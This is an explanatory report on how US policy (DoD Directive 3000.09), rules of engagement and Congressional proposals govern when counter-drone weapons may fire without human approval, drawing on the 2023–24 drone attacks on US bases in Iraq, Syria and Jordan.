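# Autonomy in US Counter-Drone Weapons: When a System May Fire Without Human Authorization

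## How a drone is engaged and where a person can authorize the shot

Counter-drone weapons are the guns, interceptors, jammers, lasers and microwave devices that armed forces use to stop small unmanned aircraft. US forces came to depend on these weapons daily in October 2023, when Iranian-backed militias began flying explosive drones into American bases in Iraq and Syria. In January 2024 one such drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The U.S. Army field manual *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) sorts drones into five groups by weight, altitude and speed. Sensors struggle to detect drones at a useful distance in the lower three groups, which go up to 1,320 pounds.

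A crew may have a minute or less between the first warning and the impact, which leaves little time for a person to approve a shot. Some counter-drone weapons can pick a target and fire without approval. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the policy on such weapons and defines categories for them.

### One engagement at a defended base

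The 2nd Brigade of the Army's 10th Mountain Division has more experience engaging drones than almost any other US unit. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts 93 drones shot down out of about 115 fired at the brigade's eight bases between October 18, 2023 and February 7, 2024. The soldiers worked from hardened command posts called base defense operations centers. Two of the brigade's battalion commanders, Max Ferguson and Russell Lemler, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that each center needed a team of nine or more to watch the radars, keep the air clear of friendly aircraft, warn the base and report to higher command.

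Detection is already automated. A radar sends out radio signals, and its software puts a symbol on a screen where an echo suggests an object in flight. Most of the brigade's radars reached about four miles. The best reached twelve and filtered out clutter that showed up on older sets as dozens of false tracks. Radio receivers can help, but they cannot detect a drone that flies a preprogrammed route without transmitting. If the sensors miss a drone, no one has a chance to decide whether to shoot it. The brigade's senior enlisted soldier recalled in Task & Purpose's *An Army brigade’s trial by fire against Iranian drones* that the drone that injured him in October 2023 never showed on radar. A crew may also dismiss a drone that the radar does detect. At Tower 22, investigators found that the crew had dismissed the fatal drone's radar signal as too far away, too slow, or "possibly birds or trash."

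Once several echoes line up, software joins them into a track with a bearing, altitude, range and speed. Soldiers call these numbers BARS, and they usually have them well before a camera can show the object. The numbers help separate drones from birds, balloons and friendly aircraft. For example, only certain airframes fly at thirty thousand feet. Tracking needs little human help. Operators more often struggled with the number of screens, because each weapon came with its own interface. The U.S. Army later ran an exercise, Desert Guardian, that fed several systems into one display, but soldiers still had to classify the drone themselves.

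The crews lost time identifying drones. Their procedure at first required someone to recognize a drone by its appearance or electronic signature before anyone fired. At al-Tanf, a garrison in southern Syria, this took so long on October 18, 2023 that the first of two drones hit the base. The crews then switched to a looser test, treating an object as hostile if it was in airspace closed to US aircraft and heading for the base at the height and speed of known enemy drones. That test compares a few numbers with set limits, so a computer could run it faster than a person. The militias found a weakness in the test and programmed drones to fly in along the corridors that US aircraft used for landing.

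Someone then has to decide whether to shoot, and with what. An officer whose battalion defended al-Asad, an air base in western Iraq, told Defense One (2024) that the decision often fell to junior officers and sergeants, who had as little as sixty seconds to make it. Sometimes they had to hold fire because they had identified the object as friendly. Software could rank the threats, match each one to a weapon, and then give the order to fire. The brigade's software was far less automated. Ferguson and Lemler describe early versions that took an operator up to fourteen mouse clicks to examine a track and launch a countermeasure.

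After a person orders the shot, the system does most of the rest. Radar data guide the gun or interceptor, and some interceptors steer themselves over the last stretch. Software can also block a shot that a person has approved. For several months, the brigade's missiles self-destructed short of the target or failed to launch when a drone had come too near the base. Engineers had programmed this as a safety feature, but commanders did not know about it. Once they did, they adjusted the settings case by case and shot down a larger share of the drones.

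Finally, the crew assesses the result and decides whether to fire again. A sensor can show that a track has disappeared, but a hit does not always end the threat. In the first attack on al-Asad, the defenders damaged one drone, but it still struck a hangar.

Pettyjohn and Campbell call this process "fully manual" and say it takes between 30 seconds and two minutes. By "manual" they mean that people identified each target and ordered each shot, though radars and missiles performed many functions automatically. The brigade's success is good evidence that people can keep up with drones that come one or two at a time, but weak evidence about swarms, since the largest drone attack it faced was five aircraft, about 15 minutes apart.

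### Which mistakes a crew can undo

In 2026, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads US military counter-drone work, published a guide to the equipment in the US inventory. Task & Purpose reported that this equipment includes lasers, jammers and interceptors. The methods differ in how much a crew can undo after choosing the wrong target. The ranking below is rough because any of them can bring down an aircraft.

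Jamming and takeover leave the most room for error. A jammer drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone navigates by, while takeover sends the drone false signals to steer it where the defender wants. A friendly drone targeted by mistake may just fly home, but it may also fall out of the sky. Broad jamming can also cut the base's own communications, including the wireless link that sets off the attack alarm.

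A laser has to stay on one spot until it does damage, so the operator has a short time to stop the shot. Ferguson and Lemler saw lasers that only singed the paint. At low power, a laser can dazzle a drone's camera without destroying it.

A high-power microwave weapon disables electronics with a burst of radio energy. It can stop many drones at once within a few kilometers, but it may also damage friendly electronics. The operator has no comparable pause with this weapon.

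Interceptors are missiles, guided rockets or fast drones that ram the target or explode near it. The brigade relied most on the Coyote, which costs about $126,500. As the trouble with the safety settings showed, some interceptors can destroy themselves in flight, so an error can sometimes be corrected after launch but before impact.

An operator cannot recall rounds once a gun has fired them. The land-based Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that the Army fielded against rockets and mortars and now also uses against drones. It fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute at targets within roughly a kilometer. Its shells self-destruct in the air, which reduces the danger on the ground but does not protect a friendly aircraft in the line of fire.

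### Three forms of human control

Suppose three drones approach a base together. The crew might approve each target before the weapon engages it. Or the crew might switch the system on and let it choose and engage the drones while they watch, able to stop it. A system could also choose and engage targets when no person can intervene, because it has no override or has lost its link to the operator.

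The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This corresponds to a person approving each target, but software may still find, track and identify the drones, rank them, time the shot and guide the munition, as long as the operator chooses what to engage. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, so a single approval might well cover all three drones. An instruction to shoot any drone of a certain model would not qualify, because the directive excludes whole types and classes of target from the definition of a group.

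An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operator-supervised systems are a subset designed to let an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," which corresponds to the crew that watches and has a means of stopping the weapon. The directive has no separate name for an autonomous weapon system that nobody can stop.

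On a plain reading, the word "before" in the definition means that a stop button qualifies only if the operator can understand what is happening and press it in time. When a drone is seconds away, the operator of a weapon classified as supervised could have too little time to intervene. The classification matters because autonomous weapons need review by senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding, unless they are exempt. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles.

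Most public debate instead uses the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop." Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the first roughly to the directive's semi-autonomous category and the second to its operator-supervised one. But the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and people who assume it does misunderstand the policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorize the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. Gregory Allen replied in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that no Pentagon policy contained such a requirement. He found it remarkable that an officer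 developing counter-drone technology thought policy forbade uses that it expressly exempted from senior review. Allen was writing about the 2012 version of the directive, and the 2023 version did not add the requirement.

The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. The wording doesn't specify when the judgment must take place, so a commander who turns on an automatic mode for one night in one sector of sky has arguably exercised it before any drone appears. Because "appropriate" has no agreed definition, it is hard to say what would fail to meet the requirement. In a 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to review and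 update the directive within 90 days.

### Capability, policy and orders

Pentagon policy limits how a military unit may use a weapon, whatever the weapon is technically able to do. The crew on shift must also follow rules of engagement, the base's own procedures and a weapons control status (a standing order on how sure they must be of a target's identity before firing). These orders may be much stricter than the policy or the weapon's technical limits. The brigade in Iraq and Syria changed how it identified drones, and so how soon it could shoot, without waiting for new weapons or a change in the directive.

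In late 2026, Pentagon leaders have been pushing to speed up permissions for counter-drone systems. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September 28 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reviewing officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. The task force's spokesman told Vincent that counter-drone capability "is more than hardware" and also takes training, policies and permissions. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memorandum has officials record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction," and that a corrected copy dated November 5 mainly changed who handles the legal reviews. Vincent lists radio spectrum approvals, safety reviews and software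 authorizations as bottlenecks. Clearing them gets weapons to crews sooner but does not by itself change who approves a shot.

The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can act more autonomously than its operators let it. Just Security reports that it can carry out an entire mission by itself and that Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop," able to step in if something goes wrong. Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort. On that account, people run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. This evidence comes mostly from the company itself, and the Altius is built to find and strike targets rather than to guard bases. But the brigade's Phalanx guns seem to be used in a similar way. They have an automatic mode, but Pettyjohn and Campbell describe soldiers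 identifying and engaging every drone by hand.

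## What Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons permits for drone defense

Pentagon policy would probably have let the brigade switch those guns to automatic mode. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any particular kind of weapon. It requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, but since 2012 it has exempted some defensive weapons from that requirement. A gun that protects a base full of soldiers from incoming drones closely fits the exemption.

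### The 2012 exemption for local defense

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), let three kinds of weapon go through the ordinary approval process for new weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons could apply any kind of force. Autonomous weapons could apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force (force without a projectile or blast) to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack. Human-supervised autonomous weapons could select and engage any target except people "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks," but only in static defense of a crewed installation or aboard a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft.

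The directive does not define "time-critical" or "saturation" attacks. In ordinary usage, a time-critical attack gives the defenders very little time to respond, and a saturation attack sends more weapons than they can stop one by one. Either kind is enough for the exemption, so a single drone a minute away could qualify. A drone that circles a base to take pictures may not be attempting an attack. Vincent describes a surge of unauthorized drones over US bases that has raised fears of foreign surveillance. The exemption would apply less clearly to an automatic weapon meant for those drones than to one meant for the explosive drones that militias flew at al-Asad.

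### When senior officials must approve a weapon

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. Paragraph 1.2.c of the new text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), generally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it before fielding.

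The rule covers new autonomous weapons and existing weapons modified to work autonomously. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change too much for the earlier approval to cover it. Counter-drone software may need frequent updates as enemy drones change, and officials have to judge when small updates together amount to a change substantial enough to require another review.

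Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets. They also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for results from realistic tests, including tests against enemy countermeasures, and check that operators can understand the controls. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

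### Four uses that need no senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four uses from this review. Each exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so the same weapon may need senior review in one role but not in another.

Paragraph 1.2.d(1) exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, whatever kind of force they apply. Since 2023, they have qualified only if they have no mode designed to work autonomously. A gun that can be switched to fire without human approval therefore needs another exemption or a senior review, even if its crews always approve each target. The 2012 version also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The new paragraph omits that requirement, though a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would hardly fit the definition of semi-autonomous.

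Paragraph 1.2.d(2) matters most for drone defense, and a weapon has to meet every condition in it:

- The weapon is operator-supervised.
- The targets are materiel, meaning equipment.
- The weapon is there for local defense, to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It defends either an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.

The 2012 policy required a weapon defending a crewed ship to be on that ship. The 2023 version adds networked defense, so a launcher on one vehicle may protect another, and a launcher may protect a base from some distance away. This suits drone defense, where a radar at one site may guide a weapon at another. The Department of Defense gives no maximum distance. The word "local" must set some limit, but the policy does not make clear whether a launcher ten miles away would qualify.

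Paragraph 1.2.d(3) is new. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment in order to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels." Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, it is not limited to local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, it could cover a supervised weapon on an empty patrol boat that engages a drone posing a slow and distant threat to the boat. The directive doesn't explain why the exemption is broader for uncrewed vessels.

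This exemption could matter more as the military deploys more uncrewed vehicles, since a supervised weapon may defend each of them without senior review. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a headquarters that would unite the services' scattered drone programs. Planners want it to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027.

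Paragraph 1.2.d(4) exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, provided they comply with the Pentagon's separate directive on non-lethal weapons. No operator has to supervise them. The policy's 2023 version no longer lists electronic attack as an example, but jamming still seems the clearest one. It is less clear whether microwave weapons qualify.

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for rewriting the directive, told reporters that the new version was "not a major policy change," according to the news site Breaking Defense. Experts who spoke to the site agreed that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits on development. That seems fair for autonomous weapons as a whole, but the changes matter more for drone defense. The Pentagon widened the range of things that an automatic weapon may protect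 without senior review, and weapons with an automatic mode, such as the Phalanx, no longer qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption.

### What an exempt weapon must still do

A weapon exempt from the senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements. It needs realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review, and the people who use it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

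Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input. The 2012 version mentioned only time. For a gun, the permitted area might be a sector of sky that excludes the runway approach. For an interceptor drone, the limits might be a block of airspace and the few minutes its battery lasts. The Department of Defense sets no figures, so a commander who intends a gun to fire automatically all night in every direction arguably meets this requirement, though perhaps not the duty to use the weapon with appropriate care.

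Commanders need senior approval to move a weapon into a role outside the exemptions. For example, if a unit took an automatic gun from its base to hunt drones in open country, with no base or vehicle to protect, the gun would need a senior review even if its software had not changed.

Officials also have to record why a weapon is exempt. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the Pentagon's purchasing rules require this record, which officials should make before formal development and again before fielding. A working group created in 2023 can advise them in doubtful cases. Investigators can check the record after an accident, but the directive doesn't require the three senior officials to sign it or the Pentagon to publish it.

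Hegseth's push for faster counter-drone approvals may rush these checks. The legal review remains, but Vincent reports that the corrected memorandum now routes completed reviews to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The task force has promised to remove barriers to counter-drone operations.

### Why the exemption does not protect crewed aircraft

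The local-defense exemption covers only materiel targets, but these include helicopters and airliners with people inside. A weapon designed to engage aircraft can therefore keep its exemption even if it might mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. The 2012 wording allowed much the same thing, because it barred only "selecting humans as targets," and a weapon that targets an aircraft is not selecting the people inside.

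Other parts of the directive do apply to such a mistake. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against something that commanders and operators did not mean to target. Designers must reduce the risk of one to an acceptable level, which need not be the lowest possible, because a weapon that never fired would carry the least risk. But only the senior review specifically checks how targeting logic accounts for non-targets, and exempt weapons do not undergo that review. For those weapons, the safety of friendly and civilian aircraft depends on ordinary testing, the rules of engagement and the crew.

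### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2023 text, any one of the officials who take part in the reviews can request the waiver. The 2012 version joined the officials with "and," which suggests they had to request it together.

In 2012, the Department of Defense also ruled out waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits that exception, but the omission probably matters less than it seems, because the waiver covers only the senior-review rule and its associated procedures, and a different paragraph requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

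A supervised weapon defending a US base wouldn't need a waiver, even against a mass drone attack. The waiver would be more useful for interceptors that had to find and attack targets on their own because an enemy was jamming their communication links.

### Five setups classified

The table applies the 2023 text to five ways of defending against drones. The Pentagon could read some of the conditions differently.

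| Setup | Category | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic gun at a crewed base, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if its purpose is to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks |
| One approval covering a particular swarm | Semi-autonomous | No, if the system has no autonomous mode |
| Standing approval to shoot any drone of one model | Autonomous | Yes, unless it meets the conditions of another exemption |
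| Interceptor that patrols far from any base and picks its own targets | Autonomous | Probably yes |
| Automatic jammer | Autonomous | No, if its effect is non-lethal and its targets are equipment |

The Pentagon's directive defines a supervised weapon by its design, so an automatic gun with a working override stays in that category even when its operator looks away. But commanders must use the gun in line with its design, testing and training. If those assume an attentive operator, leaving the console unattended would violate the directive even though the gun is exempt.

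An operator who sees ten drones on the radar and approves all ten has selected a specific target group. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives, making it uncertain whether the original approval still covers each tank. A base's defenders may have a better case that their approval still holds if an incoming swarm splits up, because their radar may have tracked every drone continuously. If five more drones then appear behind the first ten, they are not part of the approved group, so a system that engaged them under the original approval would be selecting its own targets.

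A person who gives standing approval to engage a type of drone has made a real decision, perhaps after studying how the enemy uses that model. But the system still chooses which individual drones to engage, so it counts as autonomous under the directive. At a crewed base with a supervising operator, it could still qualify for the local-defense exemption from senior review. An interceptor given the same approval over open country would probably need that review.

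Since 2023, a weapon can be away from the installation it defends, but it must still be defending one. An interceptor patrolling thirty miles out, on a route that attackers often take to a particular base, might count as part of that base's networked defense, though the word "local" in the policy weighs against this. An interceptor that roams a front line looking for any enemy drone has almost no basis for qualifying unless it is escorting a vehicle, crewed or uncrewed. An interceptor that no operator can reach also fails the supervision condition. If an operator picks each target and the interceptor only homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt.

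An automatic jammer could run unsupervised and remain exempt, because the exemption depends on the kind of force a weapon applies. The directive does not address what happens if a jammed drone falls on someone. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it may not apply at all to some tools for taking over a drone.

### Competing readings of the directive

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, reviewed the first version of the directive with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in 2013. They considered it effectively a moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but a weak one because it was temporary and senior officials could waive it. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted that version, wrote in his book *Army of None* (2018) that it cleared the way for kinds of weapons already in wide use, including supervised ship defenses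 and jammers, while requiring a closer look at novel ones.

Scharre's account fits the directive's wording better, because a requirement for approval is not a ban. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch was right that the restraint depends on the officials who apply it. The dispute makes little difference for base defense, since the 2012 exemption already let a supervised gun fire live rounds at drones without senior review.

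Pentagon officials still describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). If the official meant that a person approves every engagement, the statement repeats Colonel Pelini's mistake from 2021. It may be more accurate as a description of how crews have used their weapons, or it could mean only that a person switches each weapon on.

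Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that officials still apply the directive to the drone or missile that strikes the target, while software elsewhere increasingly combines sensor data and assigns targets. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover that software.

In drone defense, one command program might choose targets for a dozen interceptors, each of which flies to the target it receives. An official who examined only the interceptor could mistakenly call it semi-autonomous. The current policy doesn't require that reading, because its definition depends on whether a system selects and engages targets, as Bondar and Mande acknowledge, and the 2023 version refers to networked defense. But explicit wording would make it harder for a contractor to present a weapon as several parts, none of them autonomous.

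### The update ordered in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. The order did not amend the directive.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on June 5. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue the update and requires a review every year. Bondar and Mande describe the yearly review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the Pentagon already had to reissue the 2012 version, or certify it as current, within five years.

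The memorandum doesn't mention drone defense or any of the exemptions. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct, so officials could cite it in support of a looser directive or a stricter one. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast to think through the consequences. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

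The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one. According to Vincent, a November 30 memorandum about the planned Autonomous Warfare Command sets dates for nominating a commander and consulting Congress but none for the directive. Congress may learn of a revision before the public does, because the secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Trump's memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some related guidance may stay secret.

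### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on June 10. Liang reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law and spell out more of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. A person would have to be able to supervise the systems, stop them and return them to manual control through a fail-safe. The systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

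An automatic gun with an attentive crew would already meet much of what the bill requires, though it might need better records. If the bill covers unattended jammers, they could be harder to bring into compliance because the current exemption doesn't require supervision.

The Senate draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be especially useful in drone defense: if an automatic weapon began to engage a friendly helicopter and an operator stopped it in time, other units could learn of the problem before anyone died. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, but Liang notes that the department has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

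The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it is less detailed and leaves more to the department. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this version would also require guidelines for AI that recommends engagements. Those guidelines would seem to cover software that recommends which drone a crew should shoot first, even if a person orders every shot.

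House members are also encouraging autonomy in drone defense. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" to protect against small drones. A later draft dated December 8, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps that section under the Army's programs. The bill was not yet law then.

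## Who may order a shot, and under what rules

Directive 3000.09 and the defense bill concern which weapons the military may develop, field and use. A crew also needs permission to shoot, which comes from commanders through rules of engagement and local orders. Rules of engagement set out when US forces may start or continue fighting, and within what limits. A commander can use them to keep a gun in manual mode even at a base where the directive would allow automatic fire.

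Commanders rarely publish the rules for a current operation, so outsiders can seldom check why a particular crew left its automatic mode off. But the armed forces have released manuals on how these permissions normally work, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) and the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022). The manuals don't show what any unit did, and commanders may depart from the joint manual in exceptional circumstances.

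### Who holds engagement authority

Engagement authority is the power to order or permit a shot. It starts with the joint force commander, who leads all the US forces in an operation and normally delegates it to an area air defense commander. That officer can pass it down to regional or sector commanders. The US Army allows delegation down to the leader of a single air defense team when the mission and threat demand it. The junior officers and sergeants who made these decisions at al-Asad worked at about that level.

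Army commanders command the soldiers who operate a gun, but the area air defense commander controls its firing, because the rounds pass through airspace that other forces share. A battalion commander might therefore want the automatic mode on but lack the authority to order it.

Commanders can also assign the authority to fire to different levels of command for different targets. They might let a sergeant shoot at small drones but reserve decisions about helicopters and airplanes for a distant headquarters. If an automatic gun's software can't reliably tell a drone from a helicopter, the person who switches it on is in effect authorizing it to fire at both.

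The Joint Chiefs of Staff also advise keeping the authority at a high level because a lower-level command might escalate a conflict by accident. For drones, the main trade-off is between speed and friendly losses. The U.S. Army's 2023 counter-drone manual lets units delegate the authority to lower levels to respond faster, but they have to weigh this against the risk of shooting down their own drones. The Army published a newer edition in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81*.

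The joint manual separates engagement authority from "commit authority," which lets a unit prepare to engage, for example by tracking a target and aiming at it. Even when one unit holds both, the decision to engage remains a separate step. Software could therefore do all the preparation, including aiming the gun, before anyone has permission to fire. The only delay would then be the seconds a person needs to approve the shot, though that may be too long if the drone is already close.

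### Weapons free, tight and hold

Commanders can issue a standing order, called the weapons control status, for a particular area and time instead of deciding on each target. The first two columns below follow the Army's counter-drone manual. The third is this report's inference about what software would have to establish to fire without approval.

| Status | What a crew may engage | What software would have to establish |
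|---|---|---|
| Free | Any drone that the crew has not positively identified as friendly | That nothing identifies the drone as friendly |
| Tight | Only drones that the crew has identified as hostile | That the drone meets the test for hostile |
| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defense or on orders from higher authority | That the situation calls for self-defense, unless a person orders the shot |

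Weapons tight is the normal status and probably explains much of the manual operation. It allows fire only at targets identified as hostile, and a gun on automatic has to make that identification without a person. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that Patriot missile systems and ships with the Aegis combat system can identify targets automatically, with "no man in the loop." This saves time in a crowded sky, but they warn that it can lead to friendly fire and attacks on civilians, or protect the enemy by mistake, as when software labels a hostile aircraft friendly.

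Weapons free is easier to automate because the software does not have to establish that a target is hostile. It is also more dangerous for friendly drones, because many of them cannot answer an IFF signal, the coded radio query used to identify friendly aircraft. A unit's own drone could become a target just because nobody had told the gun's operators it was flying.

Commanders can also give orders about a single target. "Engage" directs or authorizes a unit to attack it. "Cease fire" stops the shooting at that target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop those missiles if it can. An operator supervising an automatic gun must be able to carry out these orders. If the software can't exclude a single track, the operator may have to shut off the automatic mode to spare one aircraft, leaving the base less protected.

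### Self-defense and hostile intent

Whatever the weapons control status, unit commanders keep the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. In US practice, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. The response must be proportional, and forces should try to calm the situation if there is time.

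Hostile intent is hard to judge in a drone because the crew cannot see the pilot, and one drone may carry a camera while another of the same model carries a bomb. The brigade in Iraq and Syria in effect judged intent from a few measurements of a drone's flight. Anyone who sets up an automatic mode has to do something similar. A commander who doubts that such measurements are good enough evidence of an attack has a sound reason to leave the gun on manual.

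Commanders hold the right of self-defense, but that does not settle how far a commander can exercise it through a gun that fires on its own. The argument for allowing this is strongest once an attack has begun. It is weaker before an attack, because nobody has yet seen a hostile act and the software would be the first to judge intent.

### How a commander can authorize shots in advance

Militaries control airspace in two ways. Under positive control, an agency identifies and tracks aircraft electronically and directs them as they fly. Procedural control relies on orders agreed beforehand, such as those setting routes, altitudes and weapons control statuses. It still works when communications fail, but it depends on everyone knowing and following the orders.

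The U.S. Army carries this distinction over to shooting, with three "modes of control":

- **Centralized:** a higher headquarters must authorize each engagement.
- **Decentralized:** the unit decides under the rules of engagement, while the headquarters watches and steps in by exception.
- **Autonomous:** the unit has lost all contact with its headquarters and follows the latest rules it received.

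"Autonomous" here describes soldiers who are cut off and may be firing an entirely manual gun, whereas the directive uses it for a weapon that selects its own targets.

Higher headquarters generally exercise close, real-time control over longer-range units such as Patriot batteries, but not over short-range units, including those with the land-based Phalanx. Short-range crews therefore already rely heavily on permission given in advance. An automatic mode extends this arrangement to the gun, which the crew supervises much as a headquarters supervises the crew, intervening only when necessary.

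Suppose a base expects a drone attack overnight. A commander with engagement authority closes the airspace east of the base below 3,000 feet to friendly aircraft from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. She declares weapons free for drones in that airspace and orders the gun crew to use the automatic mode there. At 1:12 a.m., the gun detects a drone and shoots it down without anyone approving that shot. The human decisions came earlier, when the commander gave the order and the crew switched on the mode.

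The commander in this example is following ordinary Army doctrine, which allows a weapons control status to apply to one type of weapon, one volume of airspace or one type of aircraft for a set period. Her permission ends at four o'clock, but the gun may still be able to fire after that, so someone has to switch it off or program it to stop.

Her decision is arguably better than one made on the spot. She had hours to check flight plans and talk to the units that fly near the base, while a sergeant with a minute to decide may have only a track on a screen. If she has in fact cleared the airspace, she may know more than the sergeant about what is likely to be in it.

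But she can't foresee everything. A damaged helicopter might cut through the closed block with its radio out. A crew that approves each shot could notice something was wrong and hold fire, as the soldiers at al-Asad sometimes did when they recognized a friendly object. Software can respond to the helicopter only if its designers gave it a way to recognize one. The automatic mode is easiest to justify when the sky is nearly empty, the mode is on only briefly, and the crew can still stop the gun.

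The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a commander facing many aircraft and missiles at once may have to rely on less certain identification, and risk more friendly fire, so that fewer attackers get through. They leave that choice to the commander. One sensible arrangement would be to keep the gun on manual in normal conditions and let a named officer order the automatic mode once a large attack begins. The officer would have to give the order early enough for it to help, perhaps before knowing how large the attack is.

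### A base in a war zone and a base in the United States

At a meeting in August 2026, FBI official Bryan Stevens called drones "a warfighting problem in the Middle East" but "a law enforcement problem in New Jersey" (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*). The same gun could be used in both places, but its crew would need different permissions in each.

In a war zone, commanders can restrict airspace and loosen the weapons control status as the threat grows. They still have to allow for civilian flights, including an adversary's, which may use international air corridors until the responsible authority closes them. The rules of engagement may forbid some shots across a border, and allies may have their own limits. A commander who wants automatic fire near a corridor or a border has to exclude that airspace, which can leave a gap for attackers.

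The military's standing rules for the use of force apply to land missions to defend US territory. A narrower law, section 130i, lets the military act against drones that threaten "covered" facilities, such as those used for nuclear deterrence or missile defense. Under guidance described in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* (2026), the secretaries of the military services decide which facilities qualify.

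The base commander then draws up a defense plan and coordinates it with the Federal Aviation Administration. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads Joint Interagency Task Force 401, gave the example of a commander who tells the agency which sensors and electronic weapons the base will use and makes sure they won't interfere with nearby airports. Ross described coordination rather than a veto, but a proposal to let a gun fire by itself near an airport would presumably face hard questions during planning.

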